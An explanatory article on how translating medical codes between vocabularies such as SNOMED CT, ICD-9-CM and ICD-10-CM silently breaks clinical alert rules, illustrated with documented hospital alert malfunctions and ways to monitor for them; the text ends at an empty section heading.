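# Specification loss when automated decisions rely on translated codes

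## Codes, value sets and crosswalks in automated decisions

A controlled vocabulary is a maintained list of codes with defined meanings. Hospitals, insurers and public agencies record facts in these codes so that software can find them without interpreting free text. A doctor may write "heart attack", "MI" or "myocardial infarction", but a program can look for one diagnosis code. Much of this software also acts on what it finds, such as by rejecting a claim or warning a pharmacist when a code in the record appears on a list in a rule. This requires the code and the list to come from the same vocabulary, in compatible editions. Often they do not, and somebody has to translate the codes.

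### The vocabularies and the tools around them

American medicine relies mainly on four vocabularies. One is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which covers diagnoses. American hospitals have used a national version of its tenth revision, called ICD-10-CM, since October 1, 2015. The ICD is designed for statistics and billing, and it assigns each disorder to exactly one category.

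SNOMED CT is designed for clinicians' records and is much more detailed than ICD-10-CM. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* counted 370,014 SNOMED CT concepts and 99,130 ICD-10-CM codes in editions from late 2023. Formal definitions link SNOMED CT concepts, so software can infer that eosinophilic peritonitis is a kind of peritonitis. A program that uses only the name may classify it as a blood disorder, because eosinophils are blood cells.

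LOINC identifies laboratory tests and other observations; the result goes in a separate field. According to the Regenstrief Institute's *LOINC® version 2.83 enhances global health data exchange* (2026), the vocabulary dates from 1994, holds more than 112,000 concepts and changes twice a year. RxNorm covers drugs, with names that combine active ingredient, strength and dose form. A change in any of these creates a new concept with a new code, so a rule about a single drug may need a long list of codes.

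That list is a value set, the group of codes that a rule treats as one concept, such as every code that counts as diabetes. CMS's *Codes, Code Systems, and Value Sets* (2021), a guide from the federal agency that runs Medicare, treats all the codes in a value set as equivalent for the purpose at hand. An author can list the codes one by one or write a formula, such as "every descendant of insulin-dependent diabetes", from which software computes the list for a given edition of the vocabulary. The formula saves labor, but the list may change with the next edition even if nobody has edited the rule.

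A crosswalk is a table that translates codes from one vocabulary into codes from another. The National Library of Medicine's *SNOMED CT United States Edition* (2026) includes one that maps more than 142,000 SNOMED CT concepts to ICD-10-CM. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) offers two tables for translating between ICD-10-CM and its predecessor, ICD-9-CM, one for each direction.

Good crosswalks also record how closely the codes in each pair match. HL7's *ConceptMapRelationship* (2023), part of a standard for exchanging health data, has separate labels for source concepts that are equivalent to, narrower than or broader than their targets. In the tables that HHS's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users* explains, five digits follow each pair. The first digit is 0 only if the two codes have the same complete meaning and translate solely to each other.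 The codes for obstruction of the bile duct, K83.1 in ICD-10-CM and 576.2 in ICD-9-CM, meet both conditions. The National Library of Medicine's *ICD-9-CM to SNOMED CT Map* ranks one-to-one pairs as the most useful because software can translate them automatically without loss of meaning.

### One overdose, from record to action

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department after taking too many antidepressant tablets, and the doctor does not know whether the overdose was intentional. The doctor picks SNOMED CT concept 295830007, "Overdose of antidepressant drug", which does not specify intent. Some details are already lost, such as the number of tablets or what a relative said. CMS accepts this loss as part of coding, which "almost always requires compromises in precision".

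The hospital has a rule that books a follow-up call from the mental-health team. Its author listed the concepts for deliberate overdose and added 295830007 because they thought an overdose of unknown intent deserves a call too. The rule books the call when it is applied to the original code, meaning the code first recorded, before any translation.

Suppose the record passes through a crosswalk before the test. The National Library of Medicine's *Mapping SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM Technical Specifications* (2025) gives the default target as T43.201?, poisoning by unspecified antidepressants, accidental. The translated record now contains an accident that the doctor never recorded. The hospital's staff have also rewritten the value set in ICD-10-CM, reasonably listing the codes for intentional self-harm and omitting those for accidents. The translated code is not in that set, so the test comes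 back negative and nobody calls.

No component has malfunctioned. T43.201 is a legitimate code, the crosswalk categorizes such a default as "properly classified", and the rule returns "no", just as it does for a sprained ankle. This is a silent failure, a wrong result that looks normal and raises no error.

The question mark at the end of the code can cause a separate problem. It stands in for a seventh character that identifies the episode of care, such as a first or later visit. SNOMED CT concepts seldom specify this. A program that compares whole codes character by character will not match T43.201? to T43.201A on a list.

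The National Library of Medicine states that this crosswalk is not meant for "completely automated" coding. Each target code comes with a condition for using it and advice for a human reader, such as a reminder that the episode of care is missing. Software is meant to try the rows in order, take the first whose condition holds, and ask the doctor when the record lacks the detail needed to decide. If a programmer copies only the column of target codes, the software keeps the default codes but loses the prompts for missing details.

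### How codes fail to match

Because vocabularies differ in detail, multiple source codes often map to a single target code. ICD-10-CM distinguishes a laceration of the right renal artery (S35.411A) from one of the left (S35.412A), while ICD-9-CM has a single code, 902.41, for injury to either. Such mappings are normal from SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM, since 142,000 concepts are mapped to a set of roughly 100,000 codes.

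The information lost in such merging is hard to measure. Nestor, Krishna Murthy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it for kidney disease in *Lost in transformation*, using 585 ICD codes in use at a New York hospital system. Of these, 558 mapped to 87 phecodes, which are broad diagnosis groups for genetic research, and one phecode combined 51 codes. Three nephrologists compared the ICD labels with the phecode labels and rated 39% of the pairs poor and 22% good. Where a phecode combined ten or more codes, the share rated good fell to 6%.

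But merging cannot fully explain the poor ratings. Twenty codes had a phecode to themselves, and the nephrologists still rated 60% of those pairs poor, because a phecode can be too broad even for a single code. The statistical link between merging and poor ratings also became uncertain after adjusting for the similarity of codes within the same phecode. The nephrologists judged the labels rather than decisions based on them, so a study that includes every patient with any kidney disease might lose nothing by using groups they rated poor.

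The reverse problem arises when one general code corresponds to several specific ones. ICD-9-CM code 942.33, full-thickness skin loss on the abdominal wall, could be a burn (T21.32XA) or a corrosion (T21.72XA) in ICD-10-CM. HHS lists both because the old code doesn't distinguish between them. Sometimes the missing detail is elsewhere in the record. Sleep apnea maps to P28.30 if it began in the first 28 days of life and G47.30 if it began later. Unexplained infertility maps to N97.9 for a woman and N46.9 for a man, and gets no code if the software cannot use the patient's sex.

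In other cases a convention determines the translation, which seems more dangerous. Diabetes of unspecified type becomes type 2 diabetes, and afterwards nobody can tell it from a type 2 diagnosis that a doctor made. HHS endorses the principle that a mapping cannot "add specificity when the original information is general", but sets it aside where the only available targets are more specific than the source, because the tables have to offer an acceptable translation for as many codes as possible.

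A single code may also translate to several codes that must be used together. ICD-10-CM code E10.341 covers type 1 diabetes with severe retinopathy and swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina. ICD-9-CM requires three codes for the same diagnosis (250.51, 362.06 and 362.07). A rule written for the combined code therefore has to check for all three in ICD-9-CM data.

Some codes have no match in the target code system. ICD-9-CM has no code for blood type O, Rh positive (Z67.40 in ICD-10-CM), so the HHS table fills the target field with "NoDx". A carelessly written value-set test will treat NoDx as a code that is not on its list and return "no". Such gaps are less common when the makers of a crosswalk accept looser matches. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* used a crosswalk that maps to a broader SNOMED CT concept when no exact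 one exists, and 97,126 of the 99,130 ICD-10-CM codes had a match. Nestor and colleagues, using a different crosswalk, found a SNOMED CT match for only 35% of their kidney codes, but the nephrologists rated 99% of those matches good. A high coverage figure alone is therefore weak evidence that a crosswalk preserves meaning.

The same code can also have different meanings in different vocabularies. In ICD-9-CM, V64.41 records that surgeons converted a keyhole operation to an open one. In ICD-10-CM, codes V00 to Y99 describe external causes of injury and illness. Software that stores codes without the name of their vocabulary and sorts them by their opening characters would misclassify the ICD-9-CM code as an external cause.

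Codes with identical titles can also differ in meaning. Both ICD editions have a code called "Other specified bacterial diseases", but the newer one (A48.8) includes rhinoscleroma, a chronic infection of the nose, and the older one (040.89) does not. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies* repeats the informatics researcher James Cimino's 1998 requirement that a code have exactly one meaning. A well-run vocabulary can meet this requirement, but that does not guarantee that a title means the same thing in another vocabulary.

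Finally, vocabulary maintainers routinely retire and replace codes. *Formal Descriptions and Adaptive Mechanisms for Changes in Controlled Medical Vocabularies* (2018), the online edition of a 1996 paper, sorts such changes into types that include refinement, obsolescence, major and minor name changes, and the reuse of an old code for something new. LOINC's August 2026 release discourages older drug-test terms that say only "screen" or "confirm" and favors terms that name the method. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* (2026), from an association of documentation specialists, reports both new and deleted codes from October 1, 2026. One new code, C78.31, is for cancer that has spread to the larynx, so a value set for metastatic cancer typed out in summer 2026 does not contain it.

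Hospitals do not update old records when codes are retired, so CMS tells authors to keep retired codes in any value set used to look back over several years.

### When translation must change a decision

Whether any of these mismatches causes harm depends on the rule, and a little notation makes that dependence exact. Specification loss is the difference between the decision a rule's author intended and the decision the rule gives after someone translates or revises its codes.

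Let *V* be the value set in the original vocabulary, so that the rule acts on a record exactly when its original code lies in *V*. Let *f* be a crosswalk that maps each original code *a* to one target code *f(a)*, where several original codes may share a target. After translation the rule receives only *f(a)*, so it can act only on records whose target code lies in some set *W*.

Such a rule can reproduce every original decision if and only if no code in *V* shares a target with a code outside *V*. If a code in *V* and a code outside it share the target *b*, the translated rule receives only *b* in both cases, so it treats them alike and gets one of them wrong. If there is no such sharing, let *W* be the set of targets of the codes in *V*. Every code in *V* then triggers the rule, and no code outside *V* does, because it would have to share a target with a code in *V*.

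Whether a rule can be translated without loss depends on its value set as well as the crosswalk. For example, the codes for laceration of the left and right renal arteries both translate to 902.41. A rule about injury to either artery has both codes in *V* and loses nothing, but a rule about the left artery alone has only one of them in *V*, and no choice of *W* can separate the two. The crosswalk is the same in both cases, so a general quality score for a crosswalk cannot determine whether a particular rule will translate without loss.

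Defaults and gaps can also give different concepts the same target code. If a convention assigns the accident code to every overdose of unstated intent, a rule based on that code cannot select those overdoses separately from the ones that really were accidents. "NoDx" acts as another target code, shared by all the unmatched codes.

Where the condition fails, the next thing to work out is how many wrong decisions are unavoidable. For each target code *b*, let in(*b*) be the number of records that reach it from inside *V*, and out(*b*) the number that reach it from outside. If *W* includes *b*, the rule raises out(*b*) false alarms. If *W* leaves *b* out, the rule misses in(*b*) cases. The choice for one target has no effect on any other, so with both kinds of error counted equally the best possible *W* takes the smaller number each time:

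fewest wrong decisions = the sum, over all target codes *b*, of min(in(*b*), out(*b*))

Take a crosswalk with two targets and 2,000 records.

| Target code | Records from inside *V* | Records from outside *V* | Errors if the rule acts | Errors if it does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| b2 | 40 | 960 | 960 | 40 |

The best rule that uses only the translated codes acts on b1, which causes 100 false alarms, and ignores b2, which misses 40 cases. It makes 140 errors in 2,000 records, or 7%.

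The obvious way to translate a value set is to look up each code in *V* and make the targets the new list. This does much worse here. Both b1 and b2 receive codes from *V*, so both go on the list, and the rule makes 1,060 errors, all false alarms. The procedure never misses a case, but the number of false alarms depends on the crosswalk.

Including b2 may still be the right choice. Suppose a missed case does 30 times the harm of a false alarm, as it might if the rule is used to detect suicide risk. Ignoring b2 then causes 40 × 30 = 1,200 units of harm, and acting on it causes 960, so the rule should include b2. Total harm falls from 1,300 units to 1,060, even though the number of wrong decisions rises from 140 to 1,060. Including b2 reduces total harm whenever a missed case is more than 24 times (960 ÷ 40) as harmful as a false alarm. A billing report and a suicide alert could therefore start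 from the same value set and crosswalk but need different translations, and the crosswalk's publisher does not know which use a user has in mind.

The sum describes only the records it was calculated from, so it can make a crosswalk look better than it is. If those records contain no left-artery injuries, a test will find no errors in a rule about the right artery, but the problem will return with the first patient who has a left-artery injury. The calculation also requires the original codes, because the translated ones no longer show which records came from inside *V* and which from outside. If the original codes are still available, the rule can use them instead of the translated ones. This is a practical reason to follow CMS's advice to leave diagnoses from before October 2015 in ICD-9-CM, as the hospitals first recorded them. CMS also lets authors write one value set for each vocabulary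 and group them under a common name, so the records need no translation.

The sum is also only a minimum, because it assumes that somebody has chosen *W* well and kept it current. When a new code replaces an old one and covers exactly the same cases, the translation loses nothing and the minimum is zero. But if nobody adds the new code to the rule's list, the rule misses every case that carries it. One hospital's alert for patients on the heart drug amiodarone stopped for this reason.

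## Medical alerts that stopped when a code changed, 1989 to 2018

Hospitals wrote alert rules long before they had common codes to write them in. By 1989 the HELP system at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City had about 5,000 modules of decision logic, and the CARE system at the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis had the logic for about 1,400 decisions. Each system had taken more than 15 years to build. They used different syntaxes for similar work, so a hospital that wanted another hospital's rule had to rewrite it.

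In June 1989, eighteen people from ten institutions met at Arden Homestead, a Columbia University conference center, to work out how to share medical decision rules. Clayton, Pryor and colleagues (1989) reported in *Issues and Structures for Sharing Medical Knowledge among Decision-Making Systems* that everyone there who had already tried sharing considered the meaning of terms the most basic obstacle. For example, "chest pain" can mean a crushing pain behind the breastbone that eases with rest, or a sharp pain that worsens with coughing. Doctors manage the two differently, but a database that stores only "chest pain" does not distinguish them.

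### The curly braces problem

The meeting led to the Arden Syntax, a language for writing medical rules that different hospitals could share. Each rule is a self-contained text file called a medical logic module. *The arden syntax for medical logic modules* (Pryor and Hripcsak, 1993) includes a sample module about trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic combination that can reduce neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The module runs whenever the database stores a new neutrophil count. If the patient is taking the antibiotic, the latest count is below 1,000 and the count is falling, the module sends a warning.

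Hospitals can exchange that logic unchanged, but not the query that checks whether the patient is taking the antibiotic, because the query depends on the local database and drug codes. The module's author therefore puts each such query in curly braces and gives its result a name that the logic uses. A hospital that borrows the module has to rewrite everything inside the braces by hand.

This became known as the curly braces problem. Pryor and Hripcsak explain that the designers did not attempt a common query language because the several well-known hospital systems they had looked at had such diverse vocabularies and database structures. Jenders, Adlassnig and colleagues point out in *Evolution of the Arden Syntax* (2018) that the problem affects any language for sharing rules, as long as hospitals lack a standard data model, a standard way to query it and uniform terminologies.

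The braces show a borrowing hospital which parts of a module to change, and seventeen institutions were adopting the syntax by 1993. But the braces also contain the value set. Each hospital decides which drug codes count as the antibiotic, so two hospitals can run the same module and cover different patients. The designers made someone responsible for this by leaving the name of each module's "specialist" blank, so the borrowing hospital has to name a person to validate the module locally. That person checks the codes at installation, but the codes may change afterwards.

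Later work reduced the problem but did not remove it. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* (2012) describes 2,300 medication rules that other sites could reuse only by copying them manually. Most of the organization's rules relied on local dictionaries, and the paper calls continued mapping of concepts between systems "untenable as a long-term strategy". *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* (2014) used a newer rule language that takes its data from shared templates, which made rules easier to share. Yet in 2022 Medexter, a software company that sells Arden tools, still described site-specific changes as necessary whenever a module moved to another site (*AMIA 2022 Annual Symposium, Washington, D.C*). It proposed FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, as the common data model.

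### Cimino's requirements for change

Codes change over time, so rewriting the references for each site is not a one-time job. In *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, Cimino (1998) set out how the maintainers of a vocabulary should handle these changes. His central requirement is "concept permanence", which means that a concept's meaning must never change once it is in the vocabulary. Maintainers may improve the concept's name or mark it as inactive, but they may not delete it.

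Doctors once diagnosed "non-A-non-B hepatitis" in patients whose hepatitis was neither of the two types they could identify. Many of these patients had what later became known as hepatitis C. Cimino rejects renaming the old concept "hepatitis C" because nobody can infer that a particular patient diagnosed in 1980 had that disease. After the renaming, a search for hepatitis C would return diagnoses that no doctor had made. Deleting the concept would be no better, since the old records would then contain a code without a meaning.

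Cimino also wanted codes to carry no information in their digits. Suppose code 1280 belongs under 1200, which belongs under 1000. A programmer can select a family of diseases by asking for every code that starts with 12. But if doctors decide that one of those diseases belongs in another family, the maintainers must either give it a new code or leave it in the wrong place. Either way, selecting by the first digits gives wrong results.

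A catch-all code labeled "not elsewhere classified" covers whatever the other codes leave out, so its meaning can change even when nobody edits it. When maintainers add a specific code for a disease that used to fall under the catch-all, the catch-all covers fewer cases. Cimino called this "semantic drift" and wanted vocabularies to exclude such codes.

He asked maintainers to describe clearly what they changed and why. He accepted additions and refinements as good reasons for change, but objected to changes such as reusing an old code or giving an existing concept a new code. He also expected some duplication. A doctor might record pneumonia with the modifier "left lower lobe", and a later edition might add a single code for pneumonia of the left lower lobe. A search for the condition should then find patients recorded either way.

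The guide that SNOMED International uses in its authoring courses, based on its January 2026 edition, is still organized around these requirements. Most of them protect the meaning of codes already in the record but cannot keep a rule's list of codes complete when new ones appear.

### The amiodarone alert

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that failed after a drug's code changed. The drug, amiodarone, treats irregular heart rhythms, but it commonly makes the thyroid underactive and sometimes overactive. The hospital's record system therefore suggested a thyroid blood test for anyone who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. The rule identified the drug by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099,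 and nobody updated the rule.

The alert kept firing for patients already on amiodarone, because the change left code 40 in their existing records. The rule did not match patients who started the drug after the change, because their records had code 7099. This made no visible difference for the first year, since the alert was meant to fire only for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code reached one year without triggering an alert.

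Such a decline can be gradual. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 500 patients have taken the drug for more than a year. Each year a fifth of them stop, and the same number of newer patients pass the one-year mark. During the first year after the code change, everyone who passes the mark started before the change, so the rule still covers all 500 at the end of that year. It covers 400 a year later and 320 the year after that. The number of alerts then falls by less than 2% a month, which is easy to mistake for a change in prescribing.

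Adam Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, three years and three months after it began. He was demonstrating the record system for a comparison of vendors' products and chose this alert as his example. It failed to fire for several test patients who had been on amiodarone for more than a year and had never had the thyroid test. The hospital corrected the rule the next day to accept both codes, and the number of alerts jumped.

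To estimate how many alerts were lost, Wright and colleagues fitted a linear model to the daily number of alerts outside the faulty period, allowing for the long-term trend and for fewer alerts on weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts during the faulty period, but the system produced 23,519, so about 9,774 (29%) were missing. The number of patients affected is probably smaller, because the alert can fire several times for one person.

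All of this loss was avoidable, since both codes stood for the same drug. Giving the drug a new code broke Cimino's rule against recoding an existing concept, but not his separate principle of permanence, because code 40 never changed its meaning. The alert failed because the people who maintained the drug codes did not coordinate with those who maintained the alert's rule.

### Three other malfunctions and a survey

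After this discovery, the team graphed the firing rates of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. Their paper describes three more malfunctions.

| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Drug code changed | 3 years 3 months | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
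| All reminders in the system | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | Drug-classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

Codes played no part in the lead-test and upgrade failures. Someone had apparently added conditions about sex and smoking to the lead-test rule by mistake, without specifying which values should match, and the software treated such conditions as false. The upgrade included a minor cleanup of the program code, after which the software suggested mammograms and Pap smears in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy.

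The antiplatelet alert depended on codes. It reminded doctors to prescribe a drug such as aspirin to patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. The rule identified these drugs by class, which is easier to maintain than a typed list, and an outside service supplied the members of each class. After a server restart, the service returned no members for the antiplatelet classes. The rule then classified every patient as untreated and recommended a drug that many were already taking.

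The two code-related faults had opposite effects because the value sets played different roles in their rules. The amiodarone code triggers an alert, so a missing code stops it, whereas antiplatelet drug codes suppress an alert, so missing codes make it fire more often. Extra alerts annoy people, and users began reporting the antiplatelet problem almost at once, although finding the cause took several weeks. The two faults that removed alerts each lasted more than two years. Clayton and colleagues had already written in 1989 that missing alerts are very hard to find unless some other method identifies the patients.

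Wright and colleagues then asked chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for a hospital's clinical software, whether they had seen similar problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. Eighteen said changes to codes or data fields had contributed, and 18 cited upgrades of the record system. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

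The survey is good evidence that the Boston hospital was not unusual. But it went out on a professional mailing list, and people who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to answer, so the 93% of respondents who had seen one is not a reliable estimate of the national rate.

### How many malfunctions involve codes

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, gathered 82 cases through interviews, an online form and analyses of alert data. They excluded 14 that lacked detail or turned out to be unrelated, leaving 68 cases from 14 sites across the United States.

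In 10 of the 68 cases (15%), a new code or term had appeared and nobody had updated the rule. In six more, the permitted values or their meaning had changed, as when a system began storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds. In another, an engineer edited a value set for coronary artery disease to repair one rule and broke a second rule that shared it. Together these 17 cases make up a quarter of the total. Mistakes in building a rule (14 cases) and in designing it (11) were each more common than new codes or terms.

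However, the share depends on which cases are counted. In 37 cases, over half of the collection, the rule had never worked properly. A new code can only break a rule that worked before, so the 31 cases that began later are arguably the better basis. If all 10 new-code cases are among those 31, new codes explain about a third of the failures in rules that had once worked.

One of those 10 shows that a value set can fail even if every code on it remains valid. A medical center had an alert that recommended blood tests for patients taking carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug sold under several brand names. When a brand called Equetro came on the market, the pharmacy added it to the drug dictionary so that doctors could order it. Nobody added it to the alert's rule, so patients on Equetro did not trigger the alert, although patients on the older brands still did.

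Changing a laboratory code can also trigger an alert that should not appear. One laboratory introduced a newer thyroid test and changed its code from TSH to TSH3. A rule that looked for the old code then recommended the test for patients who had just had it.

All these shares describe malfunctions that somebody noticed, which are unlikely to be typical. Users reported 37 of the 68, and users mostly notice alerts that should not be there. That may be why the collection has 33 cases of alerts that fired wrongly and only 18 of alerts that failed to fire. When a drug triggers an alert, the error caused by a new drug code is usually a failure to fire, which users are less likely to notice, so the true share of code-related failures could well be higher than 15%. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) notes that similar patterns still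 tend to recur across healthcare organizations.

### Watching the alert rate

If users do not report missing alerts, a hospital can look for them by counting how many alerts fire. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, tried this at Oregon Health & Science University, which used software from Epic, a large commercial vendor. The Boston hospital had built its own system, so the study also tested whether commercial software has the same weakness.

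They examined 226 alerts over about five and a half years. The alerts were active for a total of 8,300 alert-months (one alert-month is one alert in use for one month). A physician looked at a graph of each alert's history and picked out 21 that seemed abnormal. On investigation, four were malfunctions, eight reflected legitimate changes and nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor analysts had previously noticed the four malfunctions.

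Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months is a rate of about one per 2,075 alert-months. A hospital with 200 alerts accumulates 2,400 alert-months a year, so Kassakian and colleagues expect it to find one or two malfunctions in that time. If all nine unexplained cases were also malfunctions, the figure would be nearly four. Even that may be too low, because nobody checked the 205 alerts whose graphs looked normal.

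Two of the four confirmed malfunctions closely resemble the amiodarone case. In one, an alert steered doctors who ordered enoxaparin, a blood thinner, toward a standard set of orders. The alert fired when doctors selected a dummy drug entry that the hospital had created for this purpose. During routine maintenance in 2015, the pharmacy put the real entry on the list that doctors searched, but the alert's rule did not include it. Alerts dropped from 60 to 100 a month to fewer than 10. Some continued because some doctors had saved the dummy entry among their personal favorites.

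The other alert reminded staff in a blood-cancer clinic to record patients' height, which they need to calculate chemotherapy doses. It applied to one "department" in the software, and the hospital retired that department in March 2014. Kassakian explains in his master's thesis, *Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions* (2016), that departments in this system exist mainly for billing and scheduling, so they can disappear while the clinical work continues. Someone had posted a notice of the change, but the hospital issued more than 200 such notices a month, and each analyst had to work out which ones mattered.

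A third alert, for flu vaccination at discharge, stayed off for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it back on was on leave both times. According to the thesis, leaving it on all year would not have helped, because each season's vaccines get new identifiers that somebody has to add to the rule.

The fourth case is still unexplained. In October 2010 someone added anticoagulants to the list of drugs that suppress an antiplatelet alert. The change should have reduced alerts, but their number at least doubled, and the pharmacy specialists involved could not explain why.

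Looking at hundreds of graphs takes time, so Kassakian and colleagues also tested an automatic method, the control chart. The software calculates an alert's average count per week or month and draws limits around it. For counts, the usual standard deviation is the square root of the average. An alert that averages 100 firings a month has a standard deviation of 10, and limits three standard deviations away lie at 70 and 130. The charts raised a flag in any of four situations:

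- one count fell outside the three-standard-deviation limits;
- two out of three consecutive counts lay more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side;
- eight or more counts in a row lay on the same side of the average;
- six or more counts rose or fell steadily.

The method could be applied to the 154 alerts with a stable enough history. It flagged 62 of them, including 18 of the 19 that the physician had considered abnormal. The paper's 95% sensitivity comes from this comparison, so it measures agreement with one physician's visual judgment, not the share of malfunctions that control charts find. Three of the 62 flagged alerts were confirmed malfunctions, and the team did not investigate the 44 that the physician had considered normal.

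Many flags will always be false alarms, because alert rates also change for good reasons. For example, an emergency-department alert that warned staff about heart tracings without a matching order became rarer after the hospital let nurses order tracings when patients arrived. Someone has to investigate each change, and this gets harder with time. The Oregon system overwrote the old version of a rule whenever an analyst edited it, which is one reason so many cases remained unexplained.

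Counting how often an alert fires works best for detecting sudden, large changes. In one of the 68 cases that Wright and colleagues collected, an outside service that checked imaging orders stopped returning results. Automated monitoring detected that an alert had gone from more than 1,000 firings a day to none, although no doctor had complained.

Small losses are much harder to detect. If a new drug code cuts an alert's firings by a tenth, an average of 100 a month falls to 90, which is within even the two-standard-deviation limits of 80 and 120. The test for eight counts in a row may eventually detect the drop, but it needs at least eight months of data. A gradual decline like that of the amiodarone alert is even harder to detect if the chart's average is continually updated, because the average falls along with the counts.

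Rate monitoring is also poorly suited to the 37 rules in the collection that were wrong from the start, because they had no earlier, correct rate to compare against. It is of little use for the 14 rules that fired for the right patients but displayed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action.

Hospitals can catch some of these failures earlier by counting the codes that go into a rule as well as the alerts that come out. An analyst found the carbamazepine problem this way. Prescriptions for Tegretol-XR, a brand on the rule's list, had suddenly dipped, and the analyst traced the dip to doctors switching to Equetro, which was not on the list. Only two of the 68 malfunctions were found this way. At the Boston hospital, though, a count of new amiodarone prescriptions under code 40 would have dropped to zero as soon as the code changed, a year before the first alert went missing.

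## Translating American diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10, 2013 to 2018

The amiodarone alert failed after one hospital changed one drug code, but on October 1, 2015, the whole American health system replaced its diagnosis codes, moving from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM. *Conversion of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's Quality Indicators* (Utter, Cox and colleagues, 2018) reports that ICD-9-CM had 14,567 diagnosis codes and ICD-10-CM had 69,823, and that the structure of ICD-9-CM could no longer accommodate important diseases and procedures.

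ICD-9-CM was also uneven in its detail. It had separate codes for stress fractures of the lower leg, the foot, the pelvis and two parts of the thigh bone, but a single code, 733.95, for all other stress fractures. ICD-10-CM has specific codes for all the likely sites. It also adds details such as the side of the body, the severity of a disease and the timing of complications around surgery.

ICD-10-CM is sometimes less detailed than ICD-9-CM. ICD-9-CM had seven codes for one kind of primary tuberculosis, depending on how a laboratory had confirmed it, while ICD-10-CM has only A15.7. In obstetrics, the two vocabularies group the same patients differently. ICD-10-CM classifies spotting in pregnancy by trimester, while ICD-9-CM classified it by episode of care, such as whether the patient had delivered, and nobody can work out one from the other.

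### The General Equivalence Mappings

To help with the change, federal agencies published the General Equivalence Mappings, the two HHS tables that supplied the bile-duct and renal-artery examples above. The user's guide from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), objects to calling the tables crosswalks because the word suggests that translation is the same in both directions. The tables list the plausible translations of each code, and users choose among them to build a mapping for their own purpose.

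The forward table translates ICD-9-CM codes into ICD-10-CM codes, and the backward table does the reverse. Each table has an entry for every code in the system it translates from but uses only some of the codes in the other. Boyd, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Metrics and tools for consistent cohort discovery and financial analyses*, report that the forward table contains only 24% of ICD-10-CM codes, and the backward table only 70% of ICD-9-CM codes.

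ICD-9-CM code 599.72, for example, covers blood in the urine that is visible only under a microscope. It has three rows in the forward table, with the targets R31.1 (benign essential), R31.21 (asymptomatic) and R31.29 (other). Each row ends in 10000. The leading 1 marks the match as approximate. The second digit is 1 if the source code has no match at all, the third is 1 if it needs several target codes together, and the last two show which target codes to combine.

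Most rows in the tables that translate ICD-9 codes to ICD-10 are approximate. For example, one ICD-9 code covers every kind of microscopic blood in the urine, but each corresponding ICD-10 code covers only some kinds, so choosing the right one requires the patient's chart.

The last two digits matter for codes such as 896.2, traumatic amputation of both feet. ICD-10-CM needs a separate code for each foot, and each code specifies a partial or a complete amputation, which 896.2 does not. The table therefore lists two codes for each foot, and a user takes one from each list, so there are four valid translations. For analysts without access to charts, CDC suggests a fixed rule, such as always choosing the codes for partial amputation. This makes the results consistent, but some patients who lost both feet completely will have records of partial amputations.

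The right translation also depends on its use. Toxic encephalopathy, G92 in ICD-10-CM, has three possible translations in ICD-9-CM. If an insurer's software treats all three alike, any of them will do, but a researcher who studies only one of the three conditions needs the code for that condition. This is easy to get wrong. In its own example, CDC suggests 323.72 for research on toxic encephalitis, but its table lists that code as toxic myelitis. CDC presumably meant 323.71.

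### Why a round trip can change a diagnosis

With the exceptions described earlier, mappings in both tables can generalize but cannot add detail, so a detail lost in one direction does not come back in the other. In the earlier example, a lacerated right renal artery (S35.411A) becomes 902.41 in ICD-9-CM, which the forward table translates to S35.403A, a correct but vaguer code for an unspecified injury of an unspecified renal artery. Specific codes for the left and right arteries exist, but HHS leaves them out of this entry because a less specific code is available.

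Translating a code from ICD-10 to ICD-9 and back can also make a record false. The backward table translates K51.911, ulcerative colitis with rectal bleeding, to 556.9, which is plain ulcerative colitis. The forward table then translates 556.9 to K51.90, ulcerative colitis without complications, so a patient who had rectal bleeding is now recorded as having had none.

The same pair of tables can make a value set incomplete even if nobody translates a patient's record. Suppose a hospital's rule for ulcerative colitis lists 556.9, and a programmer converts the list with the forward table. The new list contains only K51.90, so from October 2015 the rule misses patients whose colitis comes with bleeding, an obstruction, a fistula or an abscess. These patients are likely to be among the sickest.

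The programmer can avoid this by searching the backward table for every ICD-10-CM code that has 556.9 as its target. CDC calls this reverse lookup and recommends it for converting older systems. Here it finds K51.90 and six codes for colitis with complications. In other cases it can also return codes that the rule's author never meant to include, so somebody still has to read the list.

### Boyd's five mapping patterns

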